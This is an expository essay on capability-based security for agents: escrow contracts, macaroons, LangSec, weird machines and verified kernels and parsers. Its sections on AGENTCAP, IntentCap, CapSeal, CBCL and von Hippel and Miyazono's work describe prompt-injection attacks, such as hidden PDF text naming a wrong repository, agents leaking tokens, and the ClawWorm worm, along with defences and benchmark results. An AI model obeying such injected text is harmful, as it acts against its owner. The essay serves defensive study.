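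Both parties must still trust the money issuer, the share issuer and the escrow agent, but those three need not trust one another. The 2013 paper examines only cheating by Alice or Bob, and says that a full analysis should consider every combination. Drossopoulou, Noble and Miller later specified the risk and trust in this exchange and argued informally that the code satisfies the specification. "Promptly" means only once the machines are running and can reach one another. The platform meant to restore crashed programs without losing messages did not yet exist when the 2013 paper appeared.

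An escrow agent that handles only one kind of trade is of little use to parties who negotiate their own terms, so the paper describes a contract host that will run any code they agree on. Bob uploads the contract, gets a single-use token for each role, and sends Alice hers. She presents it to the host with the code she expects and the role she means to play. If either differs from what Bob set up, the host refuses. Alice has to trust the host to run the code honestly, but she doesn't have to trust Bob's description of the code. She still has to judge whether the terms, such as 7 shares for $10, are acceptable.

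### Tokens that a holder can narrow

On one machine, the programming language stops Bob from forging a reference. Nothing prevents forgery between machines, so the JavaScript design uses web addresses that contain a long random string. Anyone who knows the string has the right it represents. Web cookies work in a similar way, but *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) faults them for being easy to steal, carrying broad authority, and lacking flexibility.

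A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without asking the service that issued it. It relies on a standard function, HMAC, that combines a message with a secret key to produce a short code. Without the key nobody can produce the right code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. The service picks a secret key $k$ and signs the token's identifier. Each added caveat $c_i$ is then signed with the previous code as the key:

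$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Suppose Ana's calendar service gives her a macaroon for her calendar. She adds $c_1$, "free or busy only", and $c_2$, "expires on Friday", and sends Ben's agent the identifier, both caveats and the last code, $s_2$. Ben's agent can use $s_2$ to add a third caveat and pass the result on. To remove "expires on Friday", it would need $s_1$, which it never received and can't calculate. When someone presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from $k$, compares the last code with the one presented, and checks that every caveat holds. If several caveats give expiry times, the earliest applies (Madden, 2024).

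This attenuates access without a wrapper, since Ana only does a short calculation, whereas Alice had to keep a forwarder running to give Bob limited access. A caveat can also require confirmation from another service, for instance that the holder has logged in as Ben. But the calendar service has to understand each caveat to enforce it, and Madden notes that macaroons have no standard. A macaroon is also still a string of bits, so a stranger can get it by persuading an agent to paste it into a message, although the caveats limit what the stranger can do with it.

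### Signed authority for AI agents

Many AI agents hold their owner's credentials for a whole session. An attacker whose text redirects the agent can then do anything those credentials allow. In several designs from 2026, the model proposes actions and ordinary software decides whether to permit them.

In Suresh and Gao's *AGENTCAP* (2026), a developer writes a policy, a policy engine issues tokens under it, and a separate gateway checks each token just before the call reaches a tool. A token covers one action on one resource, for one agent in one session, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. The example policy for sending money allows a single payment within 30 seconds, and only if the agent is already authorized to read the balance. Under this policy, the engine also refuses if the payee's name appears only in material that the policy labels untrusted, such as a note in an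 old transaction. Refusals also lower the agent's trust score, which starts at 0.8 and loses 30% with each anomaly, falling to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. After the second anomaly the agent can no longer write anything, and after the third AGENTCAP sandboxes it.

Suresh and Gao tested the design on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two public collections of tasks with planted attacks. Attack success is the share of attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and utility is the share of the user's tasks the agent completed while under attack.

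| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with it | Utility without it | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

When no attack was under way, the defence reduced utility on AgentDojo by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the model to write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used fields that the policy did not protect or label. These are good results against a fixed set of attacks, with one run per setting. The researchers wrote the policies after reading the benchmarks' task descriptions but froze them before testing. They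 leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

The design also covers agents that work together, on the principle that communication does not imply authority. If a supervisor agent tells a worker agent "you may pay this invoice", the worker still can't pay it without a token of its own. The supervisor can derive that token from its own. The new token covers the same action and resource, but it can't allow more calls or expire later than the supervisor's, and it must allow fewer further delegations. The gateway traces the signatures back to the policy engine before it accepts the worker's call. In the researchers' scenarios, it rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

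The principle concerns permission, in the sense used in Miller's dissertation. A message can still carry authority, which is broader, because a worker with no right to pay may persuade the supervisor to pay. AGENTCAP guards against one version of this by checking where the recipient's name came from, but only for the fields that the policy's author thought to protect.

IntentCap, the system described in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), bases permissions on where each value comes from. It divides everything an agent reads into four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions, and whatever the agent encounters while working. Each field of a permission belongs to one source. In the paper's example, a user asks for tables from two PDFs and a report filed in a named software repository, but hidden text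 in a PDF names a different repository. A language model drafts the permission and might copy the wrong name into it, but an ordinary program then looks for that name in the user's request, doesn't find it, and refuses.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted none that it should have refused. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks on legitimate actions. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, which is strong evidence that keeping the sources separate is what prevents these errors. But a replay contains no attacker who responds to the defence. The researchers have not yet measured how often complete attacks succeed or tested attacks on the labelling of sources.

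AGENTCAP and IntentCap both suit an assistant that carries out its owner's errands better than one that deals with strangers. A seller normally tells the buyer where to send the money, but both systems treat a payee as untrusted if it comes only from the other party, so someone on the buyer's side has to confirm the account first. Alice avoids this step with Carol's mint, because she sends Bob a purse and never learns his account number.

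In *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a local program called a broker holds the agent's keys and passwords, issues narrow permissions to use them, checks each request, and carries it out. For a web request, the permission fixes the destination and the form of the message, and the broker adds the key at the last moment, so the agent never sees it and can't reveal it. In tests that prompted agents to disclose a web key, the two comparison systems that gave agents the key leaked it every time, and CapSeal never did. In the other security tests, no system leaked a key for SSH, a protocol for controlling remote computers, or made an unauthorized request, so those tests give no evidence that CapSeal's limits on use prevent misuse. The delay was small, about 0.15 milliseconds for a web request.

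In all of these designs, one side decides what its own agents may do. Suresh and Gao list delegation between separately run agents as future work, and that is the situation Ana and Ben are in.

### Selling information

Escrow works for dollars and shares because an issuer can move them and Alice knows what a share is before she gets one. Neither is true of information. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. Suppose Bob has invented a cheaper way to make a chemical. An escrow agent can swap his file for Alice's money, but it can't assure her that the method works. If Bob lets her read the file first, she can use the method without paying. A revocable forwarder doesn't help, because nobody can revoke what Alice has learned.

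In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), Stephenson and colleagues propose to solve this problem with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Bob's agent and Alice's agent both run inside it. Bob's agent discloses the invention, Alice's assesses it, and they bargain. If they agree, the program pays Bob and releases the file to Alice. If they don't, nothing Alice's agent has read leaves the environment. This is close to the arena that Miller and Shapiro suggested, with hardware in place of a trusted owner.

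In the paper's economic model, an inventor who fears theft and has no such protection withholds the idea. With protection, both sides do better by disclosing and trading. This result depends on the hardware being secure enough for what is at stake. If an invention is so valuable that breaking the hardware would be profitable, the inventor in the model discloses only part of it, which is still better than disclosing nothing.

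The agents must also be reasonably good judges. Stephenson and colleagues allow for mistakes by giving the buyer's agent a maximum budget and the seller's agent a minimum price. If Alice sets a limit of 60, an agent that mistakenly values the idea at 90 can lose her at most 60. The limit is especially important because her agent has to read a document that Bob wrote, which could contain a prompt injection. Secure hardware also doesn't help with an invention that nobody can assess without a month in a laboratory.

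### Dependence on cryptography

Carol's mint needs no cryptography as long as every purse is on her machine, but rights that cross a network depend on cryptography. Secure hardware does too, because it proves what it is running by signing a statement. Someone who could forge the signature of AGENTCAP's policy engine could issue tokens for anything the gateway protects. Forging the hardware's signature would let an attacker pass off an ordinary computer as a sealed one and read the invention.

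A large enough quantum computer could break some of that cryptography. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that it could quickly solve the problems that the most widely used digital signatures rely on. AGENTCAP signs its tokens with Ed25519, a signature of this kind, so someone with such a computer could forge the tokens. In 2024 NIST published signature standards designed to resist this attack. Macaroons use HMAC, a different kind of cryptography that a quantum computer would weaken much less.

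In their 2000 paper, Miller, Morningstar and Frantz wanted people to write contracts in terms of objects and references and let the system turn these into cryptographic protocols, because designing a new protocol for every contract would cost too much. This approach also makes repairs easier, since engineers can replace a weak algorithm without rewriting the contracts that depend on it. Until they replace it, the weakness exposes all of those contracts.

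## Messages simple enough to check completely

Signatures and capabilities determine who may ask for what. Before Ana's agent can check either, its parser has to turn the incoming bytes into a request, and a stranger may have chosen those bytes. Ben's signature proves that Ben sent a message, but the message can still contain a malformed date that crashes the calendar.

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, an exactly defined set of strings. The code that receives input must then first decide whether a string belongs to that set. Researchers call this approach language-theoretic security, or LangSec.

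It requires a program to check each message completely against a written grammar before any other code acts on any part of the message. It also requires a grammar simple enough to make a complete check possible. Much software meets neither requirement. Programmers often write checks by hand and scatter them, so that one function tests whether the hour is below 24 while another, much later, assumes that earlier code has tested the day. Sassaman and colleagues blame such habits for much of today's computer insecurity, though they argue from theory and case studies and don't measure how much these habits contribute.

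### How hard a message is to check

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by expressive power. Each class includes the classes below it and needs a more powerful machine to recognize its strings. The table starts with the simplest class and splits Chomsky's context-free class in two, because the split matters for security.

| Class | Machine needed | Example message | Can a program always check a message? | Can a program always tell whether two grammars allow the same messages? |
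|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state machine | A day, an hour and a yes or no | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | The same, plus a stack | Offers nested in brackets to any depth | Yes | Yes |
| Other context-free | A stack machine that may guess | A code followed by its mirror image, with no mark in the middle | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | A machine with memory in proportion to the message | A code of any length, followed by an exact copy | Yes, but it can be very slow | No |
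| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | A program that counts as valid only if it eventually stops | No | No |

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. That is enough for a day and an hour, but not for brackets nested to any depth, because the machine loses count once the nesting goes deeper than it has states. A stack solves this. The machine adds a symbol for every opening bracket and removes one for every closing bracket, and the brackets match if the stack is empty at the end. The mirror-image code defeats a deterministic stack machine, which can't guess, since nothing in the message indicates where the first half ends. (Sassaman and colleagues equate deterministic grammars with unambiguous ones, which is a slip. The mirror-image code has an unambiguous grammar, and no deterministic stack machine recognizes it.)

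Checking is undecidable only in the last row. The checker can run the submitted program and accept it when it stops. If the program is still running after an hour, the checker has no general way to determine whether it will ever stop, so it may never be able to reject the message.

Comparison becomes undecidable much earlier, in the third row. The textbook proof takes an arbitrary program and considers the correct record of a run from start to finish. Any string that isn't such a record contains a mistake, and a stack machine can guess where the mistake is and confirm it, so some context-free grammar generates exactly the strings that are *not* correct records. This grammar generates every possible string exactly when the program never stops, because only a program that stops has a correct record for the grammar to leave out. An algorithm that could always tell whether two context-free grammars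 generate the same strings could therefore determine whether any program stops, which no algorithm can do.

Like the 1976 theorem on leaking rights, this result rules out only a general method, and an engineer can still prove that two particular parsers agree. The result is also about grammars, whereas two parsers written as ordinary code, without a grammar, can be as hard to compare as any two programs, even if they only read dates. That is a good reason to follow the advice of Sassaman and colleagues and generate the parser from the grammar.

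Many formats include a field that gives the length of the next part of the message, and Sassaman and colleagues count these formats as at least context-sensitive. *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (Ganty, Köpf and Valero, 2016) showed that the class depends on whether the length field has a limit. Without one, no context-free grammar can describe the format, nor can any finite number of them applied together. With a fixed number of digits, only finitely many messages exist, and every finite language is regular. But the checker for a regular language can still be enormous. For a field of $n$ digits in base $b$, a finite-state machine needs at least $b^n$ states, because it needs a different state for each length it could have read. The Internet's system for looking up website names uses 16 binary digits, which means at least 65,536 states. A context-free grammar for the same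 messages grows only in proportion to $n$, so the checker is smaller even though context-free grammars are the more powerful class.

A checker that is weaker than the language it checks leaves gaps. In SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web form becomes part of a command to a database. Several defensive tools modelled the acceptable commands with finite-state machines, and the developers of one said they had not found nested structures in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four places where structures nest in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They prefer Dejector, a tool that takes the database's own grammar, keeps only the rules needed for an application's known commands, and rejects any command that doesn't fit them.

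### Two readings of one certificate

The most serious case they discuss comes from *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009). When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank, the bank's site presents a certificate in a format called X.509. A certificate authority, usually a company that browser makers have chosen to trust, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's name. The authority's software reads the name in the application, and the browser reads it again in the finished certificate.

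The format let an applicant list several names. OpenSSL, a widely used code library, returned only the first. Internet Explorer accepted every name on the list, and Firefox accepted only the last. An applicant who controlled the first name could therefore get a certificate that a browser would accept for somebody else's site. The parsers also handled one special character differently. A checker at the authority could treat it as part of the name, while both browsers treated it as the end of the name and so read a shorter, different one.

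The signature on such a certificate is genuine, and the authority has checked the name that its own software reported. Sassaman and colleagues describe the fault with an encoder $E$, which turns a meaning $M$ into a message, and a decoder $D$, which turns the message back. Communication works when $D(E(M)) = M$. An attacker looks for cases where

$$D(E(M)) \neq M$$

and where the receiver's reading makes it do something the sender's reading would not.

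The same fault can arise wherever one component approves a request and another carries it out. For instance, a gateway might approve a payment to the first account in a request while the bank pays the last. Sassaman and colleagues raise a similar objection to intrusion detectors, which watch a vulnerable program's input for signs of attack. The detector must interpret each input as the program would, so adding one replaces the problem of checking input with the problem of checking whether two parsers agree, which may also be undecidable.

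### Being definite about what to accept

Parsers often interpret the same message differently because each is written to make sense of input that breaks the rules. Jon Postel, who edited many early Internet standards, advised programmers to be strict in what they send and "liberal in what you accept from others". The advice suited a time when specifications were imperfect and separately written programs had to work together anyway.

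In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) propose replacing Postel's principle with "Be definite about what you accept." They don't think Postel was careless about security, since a later statement of the principle includes advice to programmers to assume that the network is full of malevolent senders. Postel also limited tolerance of errors to messages whose meaning is still clear. They object that nobody can judge clarity from one message alone. A meeting on "3/4" looks clear until the reader learns that some senders put the month first and others the day. Whether a message is clear depends on the protocol's whole grammar, which determines what other messages are allowed.

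They do accept tolerance where it can't change how the rest of the message is read. If a specification lists four error codes and a fifth arrives in the same fixed-length field, a program can log it and carry on.

The bodies that set Internet standards have since moved in this direction. In the Internet Architecture Board document *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) write that tolerating unexpected input is no longer best practice in all scenarios. Tolerated errors become permanent because later programs must imitate them. For example, some servers dropped a secure connection if the browser's opening message ended with an empty optional field. These servers were so common that browser developers had to make sure the last field was never empty.

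Strictness also has drawbacks. The standard for BGP, the protocol networks use to tell one another where to send traffic, once required a network to reset its connection after any invalid update. Few networks did this, and many instead treated the affected route as withdrawn. A later revision of the standard adopted a milder response of this kind and gave exact rules for it. This is a better model for Ana's agent than rejecting everything unfamiliar. If the protocol specifies how to handle a date without a year, the agent can safely accept one instead of losing the meeting.

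### Weird machines

A parser that keeps running on bad input can be much worse than one that crashes, because an attacker may be able to program it. In 2017, Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* turned this hacker folklore into a set of definitions.

Dullien regards a running program as an imitation of the machine its designer had in mind. The computer's memory may represent one of the intended states, such as "three secrets stored", or it may be partway between two of them and bound to reach the second whatever input anyone sends. Any other condition is a *weird state*. Programming mistakes are the most common cause, but faulty hardware that changes a stored bit can also produce one.

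A program that has entered a weird state continues to apply the steps its designer wrote, although the contents of memory no longer suit them. Each new input triggers another step, so an attacker can choose a series of inputs much as a programmer chooses instructions. This unintended computer is called a *weird machine*, and an exploit is a program for it that breaks one of the original program's security properties. Attackers have built such a machine inside the image-reading code of Apple's iMessage. Nobody designed a weird machine's instructions, so the attacker has to discover what they do, and the defender has just as much trouble establishing the limits of what they can do.

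Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, object that Dullien's intended machine exists mainly in the programmer's head. They start instead from the program's source code, and define an exploit as something that makes the compiled program behave in a way the written rules of the programming language would never allow for that code. Suppose the source code asks for a customer number and returns one customer's record, but the compiled version passes on any text it receives. A crafted input can then return the whole table, which no number could do. This definition is easier to apply, but Paykin and colleagues point out an odd consequence. In one example, an attacker makes a program print its secret password, and this doesn't count as an exploit because other code linked to the program could have printed the same word without breaking the language's rules.

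### One flipped bit

Dullien's main example is a tiny server that stores secrets. A user sends a password and a secret, each a 32-bit number, and the server saves the pair. Anyone who later sends the same password gets the secret, and the server deletes the pair. It holds up to 5,000 pairs.

The security property takes the form of a game. The attacker interacts with the server for a while. The defender then stores a secret under a randomly chosen password, and the attacker interacts with the server again. If the attacker sends $n$ requests in all, the chance of obtaining the secret should be no better than guessing:

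$$P \leq \frac{n}{2^{32}}$$

Dullien then allows the attacker to pause the server once during the game, flip any single bit in its memory except in the seven cells that serve as the processor's registers, and let it continue.

Dullien wrote two versions of the server. The faster one uses linked lists, in which each entry holds a password, a secret, and the address of the next entry. Flipping a single bit in an address can defeat it, because the server then starts reading an entry one cell too late and reads a secret as a password and an address as a secret. When the server deletes the misread entry, it overwrites the defender's password with a number that the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the defender's secret.

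The slower version stores its pairs in one long row and searches the row for every request. It stores no addresses, so a flipped bit can only alter a password or a secret, in some cases creating a duplicate password or turning a number into zero. Dullien goes through these cases one by one. In each, an attacker who can't flip bits could do at least as well by sending ordinary requests, or else the change is no help because the attacker doesn't know the password involved. Imitating the flip takes at most about 10,000 extra requests, mostly to fill the earlier places in the row and empty them again. So the attacker's chance is at most

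$$P \leq \frac{n + 10{,}000}{2^{32}}$$

and the extra term is about one in 430,000. Dullien leaves two lemmas for readers to confirm from the code, and the proof covers only one flip.

Both versions accept the same messages, which are pairs of 32-bit numbers. These messages form a regular language that any parser can check completely. The two versions are equally good by LangSec's standard for messages. But once a fault has put the server into a weird state, the damage depends on how the server arranges its memory. The safer arrangement is slower because the server may have to search 5,000 places instead of following a short list.

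### An agent language that can grow

The obvious drawback of a simple grammar is that agents can't say anything its designers left out. In *CBCL*, O'Connor (2026) tries to remove this drawback while keeping messages fully checkable. The name stands for Common Business Communication Language and comes from a 1982 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy. If a program could at first only order goods by stock number, McCarthy wanted it to be able to learn later to ask about specifications and prices.

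A CBCL message is a nested list in brackets. There are eight core message types, among them `tell`, `ask`, `reply` and `error`. Agents that need more can define a dialect, a named set of new message types, each with a template that translates it into core messages. The definition is an ordinary CBCL message. An agent can therefore send a new vocabulary to another agent, which reads it with the parser it already has and doesn't need a second one that someone could attack. Before installing a dialect, the receiving agent checks three rules:

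- No recursion: a template may not refer to itself, directly or through other templates. Otherwise a short message could expand forever.
- Resource limits: the dialect must declare how deeply its messages may nest, how large they may grow and how long verification may take. The maximums are 64 levels, 8,192 characters and one second.
- Fixed core: a dialect may not redefine any of the eight core types, so a hostile dialect can't turn `tell` into something else.

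One of O'Connor's examples is a dialect for tracking parcels. An agent that has installed it might receive this message:

`(lang logistics (track-shipment "PKG-123" :route "A->B"))`

1. The parser turns the brackets into a tree. It would reject an unclosed quotation mark, or any text after the last bracket.
2. The validator compares the tree with the grammar. The word `lang` marks this as a dialect message, and `logistics` identifies the dialect.
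3. The expander finds the template for `track-shipment` and inserts the package number and the route. The sender gave no priority, so the template supplies "normal".
4. The result is a `tell` message for the tracking service that contains a shipment request. The expander does not process its own output again, so one pass always finishes the job.
5. The agent delivers the expanded message.

If any step fails, the pipeline returns an error of a defined type. The `lang` tag also helps keep CBCL a deterministic context-free language however many dialects an agent installs. Combining two deterministic context-free languages doesn't always produce another, because a parser may be unable to tell which of the two it is reading. In CBCL, the tag and the dialect's unique name identify the dialect before its own text begins.

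O'Connor proved this in Lean, a proof checker, as part of a set of 176 theorems. Others establish that the parser stops on every input and accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows, and that the check for recursion misses no cycle. The theorems apply to a parser that O'Connor extracted from the proofs. For everyday use there is a separate version of about 11,000 lines in the programming language Rust, which O'Connor tests against the proved parser but has not itself proved correct. (Some verified parsers are already in wide use elsewhere.)

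On an Apple M4 processor, the Rust version parses a simple `tell` message in 78 nanoseconds, and parses, validates and verifies it in a total of 386 nanoseconds. It processes the definition of a dialect, including the three rules, in about one microsecond. Networks usually take thousands of times longer to deliver a message, so complete checking hardly slows an agent down.

### Is the comparison fair?

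O'Connor ranks CBCL against KQML, FIPA-ACL and MCP. KQML and FIPA-ACL are older agent languages that, like CBCL, are built around a list of message types. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect language models to tools.

| Language | Class, according to O'Connor | Weird machine an attacker might gain | What the rating covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQML | Context-free | A stack machine | Message format and unrestricted content |
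| FIPA-ACL | Context-free | A stack machine | Message format and unrestricted content |
| MCP | Recursively enumerable | A full computer | Messages and the tools they can set in motion |
| CBCL | Deterministic context-free | None | Parser and template expander only |

The last column applies different standards to different languages. O'Connor rates MCP by everything that can happen after a message arrives, including a tool running arbitrary code, but the notes to the comparison exclude tools and the agent's own actions from CBCL's rating. MCP messages are written in JSON, a notation of nested brackets about as easy to parse as CBCL's, so the two would rate close together if judged by notation alone. And if a CBCL agent passes a request to a tool that runs code, then by the standard O'Connor applies to MCP, CBCL belongs in the bottom class too. O'Connor also rates the older languages more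 leniently than MCP, calling them *at least* context-free because nobody restricted their content, but unrestricted content could also include a program.

Even in a fairer comparison, CBCL has an advantage over KQML because the receiving agent checks every addition against rules that O'Connor has proved sufficient to keep the language parsable. KQML let communities add message types by agreement, with no formal check.

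O'Connor also argues that CBCL addresses the parser-level weakness underlying prompt injection, because its parser never confuses instructions with data. O'Connor cites ClawWorm, a worm that succeeded in 64.5% of attacks on an AI agent framework whose models couldn't tell their owner's instructions from other input. CBCL's parser does keep the two apart, but a language model receiving a message will still read any text quoted in it. One of O'Connor's own sample messages is a `tell` whose content is an English sentence in quotation marks. The reported security tests cover recursive templates, excessive nesting, oversized expansions and attempts to redefine the core, but none of them includes a language model.

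O'Connor acknowledges other limits. A template can't add up the lines of an invoice, flatten a list of arbitrary depth, verify a checksum computed from other fields, or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier question. Application code has to do all this, and the proofs don't cover it. CBCL also guarantees that a message's syntax is valid, but not that the message is true or that agents agree on what it means. Two agents can install the same parcel dialect and disagree about how fast "normal" delivery is, although a dialect can include worked examples that a receiver tries out first.

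The limit on meaning matters most to Ana and Ben. Suppose Ben's agent wants to offer Monday on condition that they meet near the station, and sends a dialect with a message type for conditional offers. Ana's agent can check the dialect, install it, and expand each such offer into a `tell`, but it still has no code to work out what "near the station" implies for Ana's day. CBCL's dialects define new expressions in terms of old ones, so they can shorten and organize messages, but they can't let an agent act on a concept it couldn't already handle. Somebody has to write code for that, or the agent has to pass the phrase to a language model.

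### Whether a grammar can protect a language model

In 2025, von Hippel and Miyazono argued in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* that securing systems built on language models is inherently a task of this kind. Their argument concerns the model's output. Developers often ask a model for structured output, such as a name and an age in a fixed format, or let it call tools by writing a special command. In traffic that one hosting company analysed for them, about 21% of requests involved structured output and 33% involved tool calls.

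Ordinary software then has to parse what the model wrote. According to von Hippel and Miyazono, developers build these parsers piecemeal and usually run them alongside the main application without isolation. An attacker who can influence the model's input may get it to write a damaging database command or text that exploits a bug in the parser. The remedies come from LangSec. A tool should accept only commands from a small, safe sublanguage. One method von Hippel and Miyazono describe restricts the model as it writes, so that it can produce only strings the sublanguage's grammar allows.

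The argument is convincing for the model's output. If Ana's agent can reply only with a day, an hour and a yes or no, a simple program can check every reply, however strangely the model behaves. The argument is much weaker for the model's input, and von Hippel and Miyazono hardly make it.

O'Connor asserts that deciding whether an arbitrary natural-language message will cause harm requires solving undecidable problems. Taken literally, this is too strong. Dullien notes that any real program runs on a machine with finite memory and is therefore, in principle, a very large finite-state machine. For a single reply from a model with fixed settings, anybody can run the model on a copy of the message and see what it writes. Strict undecidability requires unlimited time and memory, and an agent that writes and runs its own programs comes close to having these but never does. The practical obstacle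 is similar to the one in Ganty and colleagues' finite-state machines, where a decidable question can still need a checker far too large to build.

Any text is legitimate input to a model, so its input language is the set of all strings, which is regular and trivial to parse. The difficulty is that Ana needs a parser for the set of *harmless* texts, and nobody has a grammar for that set. Such a grammar probably can't exist, because a negotiator and a snoop can ask about Thursday in the same words, and a parser must accept both questions or reject both. Adding the sender's name would help the parser tell the two apart, but Ben may be a partner on one matter and an opponent on another.

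Some researchers have therefore defined security as a property of the agent rather than the message. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers a ban on all influence from untrusted content too strict for a useful agent. He instead compares the agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and safeguards, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the twin lacks. Dongol uses the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove that some designs meet this definition and others don't, without having to specify which texts are harmful. A relatively secure agent can still leak information, because the twin may leak it too. For example, if Ana's plan is to answer questions about her week, the twin can reveal why Thursday is difficult while obeying only Ana, so an agent that does the same still counts as secure.

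## What a proof of correctness guarantees

A parser generated from a grammar can still have bugs, and so can the operating system it runs on. Engineers can rule out many of these bugs with a machine-checked proof, as O'Connor did for CBCL's reference parser. The proof's guarantee depends on a specification of what the program should do, a model of the machine that runs it, and a theorem that connects both to the code.

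Suppose Ana's calendar program must never put two meetings in one slot. The specification expresses that rule in logic, along with the correct result of each request. The model describes how each line of code changes the computer's memory. The theorem is that, whatever requests arrive and in whatever order, the program does only what the specification allows:

$$\text{behaviours of the code in the model} \subseteq \text{behaviours the specification allows}$$

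A proof checker confirms every step of the proof that Ana's scheduling program meets its specification, so she doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. But the program can still double-book her if the specification doesn't account for meetings that run past the hour. The proof also doesn't apply when the real machine behaves differently from the model the proof uses.

### A verified kernel

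The best-known verified system is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). It controls memory and processor time and carries messages between programs. Programs on seL4 can use memory or send messages only through capabilities, so a proof that seL4 is correct also proves that its capabilities work.

Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that created the kernel, completed the first proof on 29 July 2009. By its own account, the kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long in the proof checker Isabelle, or about 3,500 printed pages. The whole project took about 25 person-years, much of it spent on new research and tools.

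Much of a correctness proof concerns invariants, conditions on memory that must always hold. One invariant might be that every capability points to an object that still exists. The proof shows that the condition holds when the kernel starts and that no operation can break it. It therefore holds after any number of operations, including those a hostile program requests.

The 2009 result was functional correctness, meaning that the C code behaves only as specified. This rules out buffer overflows and the other memory errors that attackers commonly use to build weird machines. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that extended the result. One shows that the compiled program does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Others cover security properties, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists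 as integrity (no program changes data without authorization), confidentiality (no program learns another's data without authorization), and availability (no program interferes with another's access to resources).

Some processors have more of these proofs than others. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026. The guarantees also depend on how the system is configured. Integrity, for example, requires that isolated programs have no write access to each other. If a developer gives the program that reads Ben's messages a capability for Ana's calendar, seL4 will correctly let it read the calendar.

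The remaining conditions appear in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct, about 340 lines on Arm | People have reviewed it, but no proof covers it |
| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, starts the kernel in the right state | The proof begins after the kernel has loaded |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Someone may tamper with it, or a cosmic ray may change a stored bit |
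| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The model leaves the caches out |
| The developers listed every condition needed for the kernel's own use of virtual memory | The proof checker can't detect a missing condition |
| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak (confidentiality only) | This is known to be false, because the model leaves out timing |
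| The logic is consistent and the proof checker works | The developers consider a failure here very unlikely |

The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009, though this is the developers' own count. Outsiders spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in CompCert, a C compiler that also has a correctness proof. In its middle stages, they found none of the faults they had found in every other compiler they tested.

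Verified configurations have still had serious flaws. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a flaw that let a program with enough capabilities crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors. Every earlier version had this flaw, including verified ones, because it involved the caches, which the proofs don't cover. The same release fixed a worse flaw that let an attacker run code inside the kernel, but only in a configuration without a proof. So the count of zero defects is accurate, but it covers only the proved code, not the whole system a customer runs.

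### Parsers with proofs

A verified kernel controls which programs can exchange messages, but it doesn't check whether a message has the format its receiver requires. Microsoft Research's *EverParse* generates parsers that do this check, along with proofs that the parsers are correct.

1. An engineer describes the message format in a small language called 3D. The description might specify a two-byte length, followed by that many bytes of data, with a maximum of 1,500.
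2. EverParse translates the description into a formal specification and a parser, both in F*, a programming language that supports proofs.
3. F* checks that the parser meets the specification.
4. EverParse outputs the parser as C code, which the engineer adds to the product.

Correctness here consists of two equations. Let *serialize* turn a message $m$ into bytes and *parse* turn bytes $b$ back into a message. Then

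$$\text{parse}(\text{serialize}(m)) = m$$

and, for all valid bytes,

$$\text{serialize}(\text{parse}(b)) = b$$

The first equation is Sassaman and colleagues' condition for successful communication. The second means that each message has only one valid encoding. If two different strings of bytes had the same meaning, serializing that meaning could reproduce only one, and the equation would fail for the other. If the certificate authority and the browsers had used parsers built from one such description, they would have read the same list of names in each certificate, though they could still have disagreed about which names to trust.

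Project Everest's *3d* documentation also describes a guarantee against double fetches, which are dangerous when sender and receiver share memory. If a receiver checks a length and later reads it again, a hostile sender can change the length between the two reads. Code generated by EverParse never reads the same part of a message twice.

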